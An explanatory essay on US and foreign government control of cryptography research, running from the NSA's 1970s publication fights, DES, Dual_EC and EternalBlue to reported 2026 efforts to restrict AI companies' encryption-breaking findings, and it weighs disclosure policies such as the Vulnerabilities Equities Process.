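The NSA began to lose its near monopoly on American cryptography in the mid-1970s, when academics published the idea of public-key encryption. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned a society of engineers that presenting cryptography papers at international meetings might break the arms-export laws. That October, Martin Hellman of Stanford, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, presented two students' papers himself because the university's lawyers weren't sure they could protect the students.

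In April 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two civilian inventions. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had designed a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Davida and Nicolai both went to the press, and Davida's university also protested. Officials lifted the order on Davida's device in June and the one on the scrambler in October.

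Bobby Inman, director of the NSA since 1977, conceded that the order on Davida had been a mistake, but he stood by the underlying claim. In a rare public speech in January 1979, he warned that unrestrained public discussion of cryptology could damage the government's ability to intercept foreign signals and protect its own. He suggested that the NSA might need new legal powers over private research.

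In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and lawyers, including the NSA's general counsel. The agency favored a law requiring authors to submit papers for review. In February 1981 the group instead recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send their papers to the NSA and could refuse any changes it requested. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraints were unnecessary and would harm research. In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told scientists that if they did not cooperate they would face a "tidal wave" of public anger and harsher laws.

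Some researchers sent the NSA their papers, and the agency asked for few changes. But the arrangement mattered less as the field grew. Cryptographers started an annual conference in 1981, many of the best worked abroad, and nobody had to submit papers to the agency. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, and the agency asked the company not to publish it. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. The government took no action, and Merkle published the work soon afterward.

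An order in January 1987 showed how clumsy compelled secrecy could be. At the Army's request, the patent office imposed secrecy on a method of proving one's identity that Amos Fiat, Uriel Feige and Adi Shamir, who worked in Israel, had already described at conferences. Their method was an early practical use of zero-knowledge proofs, which Google later used to keep its quantum circuit secret. Officials withdrew the order within days, reportedly after the NSA intervened.

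Voluntary secrecy has worked better in smaller groups. Mark and Scher (2025) recall in *Governing AI R&D* that from 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard held back papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One of the papers showed that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Three AI companies are easier to persuade than hundreds of professors, so in this respect the NSA's position in 2026 is closer to Szilard's than to Inman's. In another respect it is worse than Szilard's, because a rival's AI model may get the right answer where the German scientists did not.

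### Knowledge that is born secret

The government's strongest power over private knowledge concerns nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, as Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains. Officials do not have to decide to make it secret, as they normally would, and the rule applies even to work in a private laboratory that the government did not fund or know about.

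Officials have rarely used this power against private research. In 2001 they classified a laser method of enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex had developed. The Federation of American Scientists first called this the only such case, then corrected itself after current and former officials remembered two others. One was laser fusion work by a private company in the early 1970s.

The best-known attempt to enforce the rule was against the magazine The Progressive in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for it explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, using public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued to stop publication, and in March Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He reasoned that wrongly limiting freedom of the press would be less serious than wrongly allowing an article that could contribute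 to nuclear war.

The magazine appealed, and its supporters showed how much of the secret was already public. One of them found a report with similar details on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. On September 16, while the appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter from computer programmer Charles Hansen containing much of the same information. The government dropped its suit the next day, and The Progressive ran the article in November. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

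An order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, and American courts presume that it violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Mark and Scher say the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to block publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Warren thought an article about the hydrogen bomb was different and barred its publication, but his injunction kept it out of print for only six months.

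The Atomic Energy Act could apply to an AI model that worked out a nuclear bomb design, but it does not cover encryption. Mark and Scher treat the Act as a precedent for a new law that would classify dangerous AI research. They expect such a law to face the same First Amendment test, and only Congress could pass it.

### Export controls and the Bernstein case

Export controls cover technical information as well as goods. Sharing controlled information with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, so the rules can apply to a conversation between two colleagues in San Francisco. For decades they also covered encryption. According to Blockworks' *Code is speech*, the government classed encryption tools with keys longer than 40 bits as weapons and required anyone who wanted to publish one abroad to register as an arms dealer.

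Under these rules, the State Department in 1994 let people export a book containing the source code of several ciphers, but not a floppy disk with the same code. Federal prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years after his free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad, and closed the case in 1996 without charges.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, brought the main challenge. He had written a short encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with an explanatory paper. The State Department told him in 1992 that he needed a license, and he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech, because programmers read it to learn one another's ideas. When the government moved most encryption rules to the Commerce Department, Patel struck down the new version too. Her August 1997 ruling called the rules "an unconstitutional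 prior restraint," as quoted by EFF (2008), the digital rights group that supported Bernstein.

In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials could refuse a license on vague grounds, take as long as they liked, and avoid court review. EFF announced that the court had found the encryption export laws unconstitutional. But in September the full court decided to rehear the case, which canceled the panel's ruling. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules and let people post most public source code after notifying officials. The case went back to Patel, who dismissed it in 2003 after government lawyers said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's research.

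Bernstein got to publish, but the decision in his favor binds no court. A similar ruling from another appeals court, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), still stands. It holds that the First Amendment protects source code, but leaves open how much the government may regulate it. A research paper in ordinary English has a stronger claim to protection than code, since it doesn't run on a computer.

Today's export rules exempt most public information, so they restrict private sharing much more than publication. The exemption for basic research covers only results that the researchers are free to publish and intend to. A company that keeps an attack on encryption secret may therefore need a license to discuss it with its own foreign staff, though it probably wouldn't need one if it published the attack, because the control list includes technology for breaking codes.

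### Secrecy by contract

A company can also sign away its right to publish. Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information* quotes an order that lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had someone produce it. A company's own discovery doesn't qualify, but work under a government contract can, and so can the NSA's assessment of a discovery that a company has reported. Publishing classified information about the government's codes is a crime.

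These limits come mainly from executive orders. *The Protection of Classified Information*, a Congressional Research Service report, notes that the Supreme Court has never decided how far Congress may restrict the president's power to classify. A president could rewrite the current order to cover more private research, though the First Amendment would still apply.

People with security clearances sign agreements that bind them for life. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld such an agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency's approval. The Court let the government take his profits from the book, even though it contained no classified information. A researcher who accepts a clearance to hear what the NSA knows may therefore need permission to publish related work years later.

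Something like this may already be happening. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, the people who know about the weaknesses in encryption are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to information if they speak. He also reports that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, had heard from a source that one widely used elliptic curve was "broken," a word cryptographers use even for attacks nobody can carry out. If that is right, the secrecy agreements have protected the method of attack better than the name of the target.

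### What could support the 2026 restrictions?

By December 2026 the NSA had reportedly asked AI companies to pause cryptography research and was considering clearances for researchers, limits on customers and a first look at new findings. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) says the agency's legal authority is unclear.

None of the existing tools fits well.

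| Tool | What it covers | Could it stop a company publishing an attack on encryption? |
|---|---|---|
| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent applications | Only if the company applies for a patent |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons and materials | No |
| Export controls | Technology shared with foreigners | Probably not, but they could restrict private sharing |
| Classification | Information the government owns, controls or ordered | Only for work under contract or information from officials |
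| Court injunction | Any publication that meets the First Amendment test | Possibly, for the method |
| Informal request | Whatever the company agrees to | Yes, while the company agrees |

The NSA is an intelligence agency and doesn't regulate private research. Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* shows that Congress assigned the NSA to write AI security guidance in the defense act for fiscal 2026, but that the section applies mainly to the government. In mid-2026, the law firm Paul Weiss found no overarching federal rules for AI, only executive orders and export-control directives.

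A first look has the best precedent of the NSA's three ideas. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry, to require developers to report on powerful models. A similar order could require reports without forbidding anyone to publish, though the law's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

Clearances would be harder to impose. The government often requires them for secret contract work but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). Officials could make clearances a condition of contracts or briefings, or use export controls to keep foreign staff away from the work, but neither measure would cover an American working only on company research.

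The government could use export controls to limit foreign customers' access. To limit Americans' access, it would probably need a new law, although the companies have already promised some limits of their own. Mark and Scher think courts would accept a licensing system for AI models if Congress created it and developers could get prompt decisions and appeal them. Their reasoning applies to products, and a ban on academic papers would face a harder legal test.

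The government could ask a court to stop a particular paper, as it did with The Progressive. Its own statement that the weaknesses pose no "immediate and widespread threat" would weaken its case. Government lawyers could answer that the threat is remote only because the method is secret, and that nobody can protect messages an adversary has already copied. This would be a serious argument for suppressing the method, but a much weaker one for suppressing the name of the affected algorithm.

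### What a company risks by refusing

A company breaks no law by ignoring a government request not to publish a finding. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade private parties but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. A company that challenged a polite request in court would have to show that the request was really a threat.

A government can pressure a company without stating a threat. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he likens to "a secret regulatory regime." The export controls of June 2026 also kept Anthropic's two best models off the market for 19 days. A company that hopes to release its next model on time therefore has a reason to cooperate on cryptography.

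Anthropic has won one such fight, at least temporarily. The Defense Department labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over how the Pentagon could use its models. In March 2026 a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the government had acted to punish Anthropic for its public criticism. The court called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation," as quoted by EFF. The ruling suggests that courts will protect a company that speaks out, but a lawsuit takes money and time, and a few weeks' delay can erase much of an AI developer's lead.

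If a company agrees willingly, perhaps nobody can challenge the arrangement. An academic who loses access to a model would have to show that the government caused the loss, and in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled that social media users lacked standing because they couldn't prove a similar link. Companies are free to restrict their own products, and Altman has already said the government is right to make these decisions.

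### Britain and China

British ministers have broader powers. The patent office can forbid an applicant to publish an invention if publication might harm national security, much as in the United States. Castro notes that the Investigatory Powers Act also lets the government issue notices requiring communications providers to provide technical capabilities, and a provider generally may not reveal that it has received one. The act covers telecommunications operators, so it is uncertain whether it would apply to an AI developer's research. British judges don't apply the American presumption against prior restraint, and in the 1980s they temporarily barred newspapers from printing material from *Spycatcher*.

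China goes much further. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. Researchers need official agreement to publish a flaw before a fix exists, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. In late 2021, Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used program, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the government too. These rules are about product flaws and may not cover a purely mathematical attack, but China's state secrets law is broad enough that officials could probably suppress one anyway.

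## Can governments be trusted with findings they keep secret?

The NSA protects American government systems and breaks into foreign ones. It can exploit a weakness in encryption only until its targets switch to something stronger, and most of its targets use the same encryption as everyone else. NSA staff who protect American systems therefore want people to switch quickly, while those who eavesdrop would rather they didn't. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Soghoian's complaint that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield" making the decisions.

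Officials acting in good faith can still misjudge whether to keep a finding secret. Suppose a secret weakness brings in intelligence worth $10 million a month, but in any month there is a 3% chance that a hostile country is also using it and doing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $30 million a month, so the public would be better off if the weakness were repaired. But most of that damage falls on companies, ordinary users and foreigners. An agency that counts only a quarter of it puts the damage at $7.5 million, which is less than the intelligence is worth, and keeps the secret.

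The answer also depends heavily on the 3%. American officials use the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us," for a weakness they think no one else can exploit. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2013 that the agency felt less obliged to fix a weakness if using it took, for example, "four acres of Cray computers in the basement" (Cray made supercomputers). An attack on encryption that needs months of computing would fit that description.

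### DES: better tables, shorter key

In the early 1970s the US government wanted a standard cipher for unclassified data, and IBM offered one. While designing it, IBM's researchers discovered an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then works out the key from how those differences change inside the cipher. IBM consulted the NSA, which apparently knew of the attack already. The designers chose the cipher's substitution tables, which replace one group of bits with another, to resist the attack. At the NSA's request, IBM didn't explain the choice.

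The cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Many outsiders suspected that the unexplained tables hid a back door, a deliberate weakness that only its maker can use. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and found that DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that the designers had known about it. He said that explaining the tables would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and would have narrowed the United States' lead in cryptography.

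However, according to its own declassified history, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the DES key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key is 256 times easier to find by trial and error than a 64-bit one. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day. In 1998 the EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours.

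The NSA thus supported a cipher that resisted clever attacks but not expensive ones, which suited the agency because it had a very large budget. Companies that used DES got good protection from criminals for about 20 years. But they couldn't make an informed choice about relying on it against foreign governments, because officials publicly dismissed the worry that its key was too short.

### An invention hidden for 27 years

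Britain's GCHQ kept a way to protect messages secret. In 1970 one of its researchers, James Ellis, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, essentially the one now called RSA, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ told the NSA but made little use of the idea.

Diffie and Hellman published the idea in 1976, along with a method like Williamson's. RSA, which is similar to Cocks's method, followed in 1977. GCHQ had been six years ahead on the general idea, four on Cocks's method and two on Williamson's, but it said nothing publicly until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

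The public lost little from GCHQ's secrecy, but only because academics made the same discovery. Otherwise, nobody would have had secure online payments for as long as it lasted. The last 20 years of secrecy are especially hard to justify, because the invention was already public. Agencies often keep such secrets because releasing an old discovery would show outsiders how capable they were, and nobody inside would gain much from it.

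### Dual_EC: a back door in a standard

Encryption programs need random numbers to make keys, and an attacker who can predict those numbers doesn't have to break the cipher. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four ways to generate random numbers, one of which, Dual_EC, came from the NSA. Dual_EC relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, whose origin nobody explained. Multiplying a point on the curve by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is extremely hard.

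The suspected back door works like this.

1. At each step the generator has a hidden number, *r*. It computes *r*Q and outputs most of the result.
2. It also computes *r*P, which determines its next hidden number.
3. Whoever chose the points could have picked a secret number *d* and set P equal to *d*Q.
4. That person sees an output, tries the 65,536 possibilities for the missing part, and recovers *r*Q.
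5. Multiplying *r*Q by *d* gives *r*P, and with it every later output.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007, without accusing anyone, but NIST left Dual_EC in the standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by its former contractor Edward Snowden. The New York Times identified Dual_EC as one of those standards. That month NIST advised people to stop using it, and in 2014 NIST removed it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC the default in the company's software. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

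Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency knows *d*, and it has never admitted to a back door. Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, conceded in 2015 only that the agency should have dropped Dual_EC after the 2007 warning. Most cryptographers think the circumstantial evidence is strong enough to conclude that there was a back door.

If the NSA did plant it, this was a clear example of a NOBUS weakness, because only someone who knew *d* could use it. It still went wrong. Juniper Networks used Dual_EC in its firewalls with a different Q, and in 2012 intruders secretly replaced that Q with their own. This would have let them read traffic that Juniper's customers thought was private. Juniper didn't notice the change until December 2015.

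### EternalBlue: a stolen weapon

EternalBlue was an NSA program that used a flaw in Windows file sharing to take over computers. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years, gathering intelligence that one of them called "unreal," and had debated whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue, the program that exploited it. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On May 12 the WannaCry worm used it to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting about a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June the Russian military used EternalBlue in the NotPetya attack, which did about $10 billion of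 damage by a White House estimate. *Auditing the Government’s Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) treats the two attacks as evidence of the risks when a government uses such flaws.

The thieves may not have been the first outsiders to get the NSA's tools. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using related tools since March 2016. The group may have got them after seeing the NSA use them, since a spy agency exposes some of its methods each time it attacks a skilled opponent.

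Microsoft's users had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry, and those who did were safe from it. The late warning was still useful because a Windows patch takes minutes to install. A late warning about a stolen attack on encryption would help much less, because replacing the encryption takes years and the thieves could use the attack for most of that time.

### When the NSA spoke up

The NSA has also fixed a flaw it could have exploited. In 1995 it withdrew SHA, a two-year-old standard for computing hashes, and replaced it with a slightly altered version called SHA-1. It said that the change corrected a flaw but did not describe the flaw. Three years later two French researchers published an attack that worked on the original but not on the replacement. The NSA had given the public the repair immediately without showing attackers how to exploit the flaw.

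On January 14, 2020, the NSA announced that it had found a critical flaw in Windows 10 and reported it to Microsoft. In *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains*, Loomis and Scott (2021) explain that attackers could have used the flaw to decipher encrypted web traffic and disguise malicious programs as Microsoft's own. Those abilities would have been valuable to a spy agency. Loomis and Scott also call the public announcement unusual.

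| Secret | When the agency had it | When others had it | How they got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | About 1990 | Rediscovery |
| Public-key encryption | 1970–1974 | 1976–1977 | Rediscovery |
| Flaw in the first SHA | 1995 or earlier | 1998 | Rediscovery |
| Suspected back door in Dual_EC | 2006 or earlier | 2012 | Intruders substituted their own |
| EternalBlue | About 2012 or earlier | 2016 or 2017 | Theft, and perhaps observation |

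The table makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because it can't include any that an agency still holds. But all the rediscoveries in it date from when people did the mathematics by hand. If AI models in several countries can now do the same searches, an agency that expects 16 years of exclusive use may get far less.

### How the US decides what to keep

The US government has a formal procedure for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" are the competing interests of different agencies. Ambastha, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, traces the process to a working group set up under President George W. Bush in 2008. Officials wrote the first version in 2010, and revived it in 2014 after it fell into disuse. The current rules, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favor disclosure unless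 there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

A flaw goes through these steps.

1. An agency that learns of a new, unpublished flaw sends it to the VEP secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other members within one business day.
3. Members have five business days to say whether the flaw affects their work and whether they agree.
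4. If they disagree, their experts have seven business days to look for a compromise.
5. The Equities Review Board decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote.
6. A member that objects can appeal to more senior officials through the National Security Council.
7. If the decision is to disclose, an agency tells the maker, within seven business days if possible. If not, the board reconsiders the flaw every year.

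The board has ten members: the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Office of Management and Budget. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department. Nobody represents the public, the makers of the affected products or other countries.

Members weigh four sets of considerations. The first covers defense, including how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it, and whether users would install a fix. The second is how useful the flaw is for spying, military operations and police work, and whether the agency has another way to get the same information. The third and fourth are possible harm to the government's relations with industry and with other countries. The rules don't specify how much weight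 to give each set.

### What the process leaves out

The most important exception covers flaws that come with a promise of secrecy to a seller or foreign partner. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. The FBI then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of a tool but not an explanation of how it worked. Any agency can avoid review by buying tools on the same terms.

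Under a special rule, an agency that finds a flaw in NSA-approved encryption must report it to the NSA, which takes responsibility for the flaw and submits it for review. The NSA therefore writes the first account of how serious the flaw is, even though it has the most to gain from it.

The US government has published little data on how it handles the software flaws it knows about. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The other 9% included some that makers had already fixed. The percentage counts a trivial bug the same as a flaw like the one behind EternalBlue. In 2025 the journalist Kim Zetter reported the first official count for the government's whole review process, which showed that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had initially decided to keep secret. The government didn't reveal how many it was still holding.

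If the government disclosed 39 flaws a year and that was 91% of the total, it would keep about four a year. RAND estimated that such secrets survive for 6.9 years on average, so the government would hold about 27 at a time. Jason Healey of Columbia University similarly estimated in 2016 that it held dozens. This rough calculation combines figures from different years and agencies, but it is some evidence against the fear that the government hoards thousands of flaws. Even a few dozen can do great harm if one is as dangerous as the flaw EternalBlue exploited.

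The White House defended keeping some flaws secret by saying that the government needs ways to act against "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise go undetected. The argument is reasonable, and outsiders will never see most of the evidence for it because successful operations usually stay secret. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, summarized the government's answer on whether defense comes before offense as "it depends." *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) concluded that the government's process for deciding which flaws to disclose lacked accountability, transparency and public trust. The process is also only a policy, so a president can change it without asking Congress.

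The VEP would probably cover the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026, because it applies whenever the government "obtains knowledge" of an unpublished flaw in information technology. No official has said publicly whether the board considered them. If it did, its usual remedy of telling the maker would have helped little, since an encryption method has thousands of users and no single maker. The government also couldn't have kept these weaknesses to itself, because the companies knew about them too, which is an advantage of private discovery as long as the companies remain free to speak.

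### Secrecy in 2026

VandeHei calls the government's handling of the encryption findings "smart, proactive thinking" and reports that the NSA issued its December warning sooner than even the companies expected. An agency that wanted only to exploit the weaknesses would have had little reason to hurry. But he couldn't fully explain why the administration hides the NSA's role in slowing some unreleased models.

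The government has been just as secretive about its voluntary framework for testing AI models. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that officials wouldn't disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text that month under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group argues that officials are choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

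According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides reached an agreement in September, but officials then declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's October 30 letter. Officials had found 30 records and withheld all 60 pages.

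| Records withheld | Pages | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order that discusses the legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations, legal advice |
| 28 messages naming the partners cleared for early access to a model | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential customer lists |

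The case for secrecy is strongest for the 28 messages. A list of organizations with early access to a powerful model would show a foreign spy agency where to try to steal it. Officials have a weaker case for hiding the whole framework. It may describe classified tests, but a company's deadlines, its right to object and the consequences of refusing are not obviously dangerous to know. Governments are usually allowed to withhold documents like the draft order, but they could explain the framework's legal basis in a new statement without releasing the draft.

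The officials' other main reason for secrecy in 2026 was fear of theft, particularly by China. That is a good reason to keep the details of an attack secret, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know how many models the government has delayed, or for how long.

### Did the NSA already know?

Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the companies found them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. If the NSA knew, it left the public exposed for years, and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) failed or never applied.

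The public evidence is mixed. In 2005 the NSA approved elliptic-curve methods for protecting classified American information, which would have been reckless if it had known of a practical attack. In August 2015 it advised organizations that hadn't adopted those methods not to spend much on doing so, because it was planning a move to encryption that could withstand quantum computers. It also kept a 384-bit curve on its approved list but dropped P-256, the 256-bit curve that Schneier's source described as "broken" in 2026.

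Some cryptographers speculated in 2015 that the NSA had found an attack. But concern about quantum computers is enough to explain the agency's advice, and a general preference for longer keys could explain why it dropped the shorter curve. The episode is better evidence that partial secrecy makes people suspicious than that the NSA knew of a flaw.

Soghoian also criticizes the December announcements. NIST is responsible for civilian encryption standards, yet its statement named no algorithm and didn't make clear whether the problem involved quantum computers at all. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the warnings.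 With so little official detail, companies deciding how much to spend on emergency upgrades had to rely on outside experts who disagreed.

### Which government hears first?

People in every country use the same few encryption methods, so a weakness reported only to Washington affects many governments that don't know about it. In 2026 the NSA briefed Britain, a close intelligence partner, before the companies confirmed their role. By contrast, *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (Зеркало.az, 2026), an Azerbaijani summary of Politico's reporting, describes EU officials trying to assess the risks and calm the public with little reliable information. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) adds that Europeans fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies as the final judge of Europe's security.

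European defenders got the main practical advice, to move to post-quantum encryption, at the same time as the American public, but they couldn't judge how urgently to act. They also had reason to doubt what the US told them, because from 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to more than 100 countries. A government that remembers this can't easily tell whether an American reassurance is honest or meant to keep it using encryption that the NSA can read.

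Reporting to every government would create a different danger. China requires makers to report product flaws to its industry ministry, and its intelligence ministry runs one of the country's main flaw databases. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the database was slow to publish some of the most dangerous flaws, apparently while intelligence officers considered using them. The company later found that someone had changed the publication dates of 267 of the 268 entries it had flagged as suspiciously late.

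If the United States demands to see every code-breaking result first, China, France and India could demand the same. A company that does business in all four countries might then have to give the same attack to four intelligence services before any of its users learned of it.

### Safeguards

The simplest reform is for companies to report to a civilian body. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government on encryption, and wants outside cryptographers briefed and allowed to talk. NIST gains nothing from leaving a weakness unrepaired. But it included Dual_EC in a standard because it trusted the NSA, which the law requires it to consult. After that scandal, outside reviewers urged NIST to hire enough cryptographers to judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST would still need help, since VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency able to handle an encryption crisis.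 If a civilian body received the reports, however, the NSA would advise on them without controlling who else saw them.

Congress considered something similar in 2017. A bipartisan bill would have written the VEP into law and put the Department of Homeland Security in charge, but it never passed.

A more drastic option is to separate defense from spying. A review group appointed by President Obama recommended in 2013 that the NSA's defensive arm become a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its defensive and offensive staff in 2016, arguing that each learned from the other. France and Germany both have separate defensive agencies, but formal separation isn't enough on its own. Leaked documents published in 2015 showed that the German agency had helped the federal police develop spyware.

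Britain has kept the two jobs together under more supervision. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, and a senior civil servant chairs the board that decides whether to keep a flaw secret. The chair usually comes from the centre and so is a defender, whereas the NSA runs the secretariat in the American process. The centre's head chairs a separate committee that oversees the British process, and an independent commissioner reviews how it works.

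Secrets could also expire on a fixed date. The VEP's board reviews each secret yearly but can renew it as often as it likes. If it renewed 80% of them each year, about a third would still be secret after five years. American classified information normally becomes public after 25 years, and code-breaking information can stay secret longer, which is too late for someone who needs to replace weak encryption now.

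A single short deadline for disclosure could expose an attack before people have replaced the affected method. Setting a separate deadline for each level of disclosure would be safer. For example, the government might have 30 days to announce that a weakness exists and a year to name the affected method, but could withhold the attack itself until most users had replaced that method. Any extension would need approval from someone outside the agency that benefits from the secret.

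Legislators can see secrets that the public can't. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the NSA's part in DES and published a short summary. It disclosed that the agency had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key and had indirectly helped with the tables. Cryptographers couldn't confirm the second point until years later. A VEP count also exists only because Congress passed a law in 2019 that requires yearly reports on the process.

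This kind of oversight is limited because overseers may be unable to correct false public statements about what they learn in secret. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew the answer was wrong but couldn't say so publicly without revealing classified information. The public found out three months later through Snowden's leaks.

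Companies could also report to several recipients at once, so that no single agency could bury a finding. If each of three independent recipients had a 40% chance of sitting on a report and a 2% chance a year of leaking it, the chance that all three would sit on it would be about 6%, and the chance of a leak would rise to about 6% a year. The gain would disappear if one recipient were the NSA and the other two followed its lead, as close allies might. It would be greater if the recipients had different jobs, such as NIST, a congressional committee and a European defensive agency.

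The risk of a leak matters less if most recipients learn only which method is weak and how weak it is. That is enough for them to begin replacing it, and anyone who steals the report still has to find the attack.
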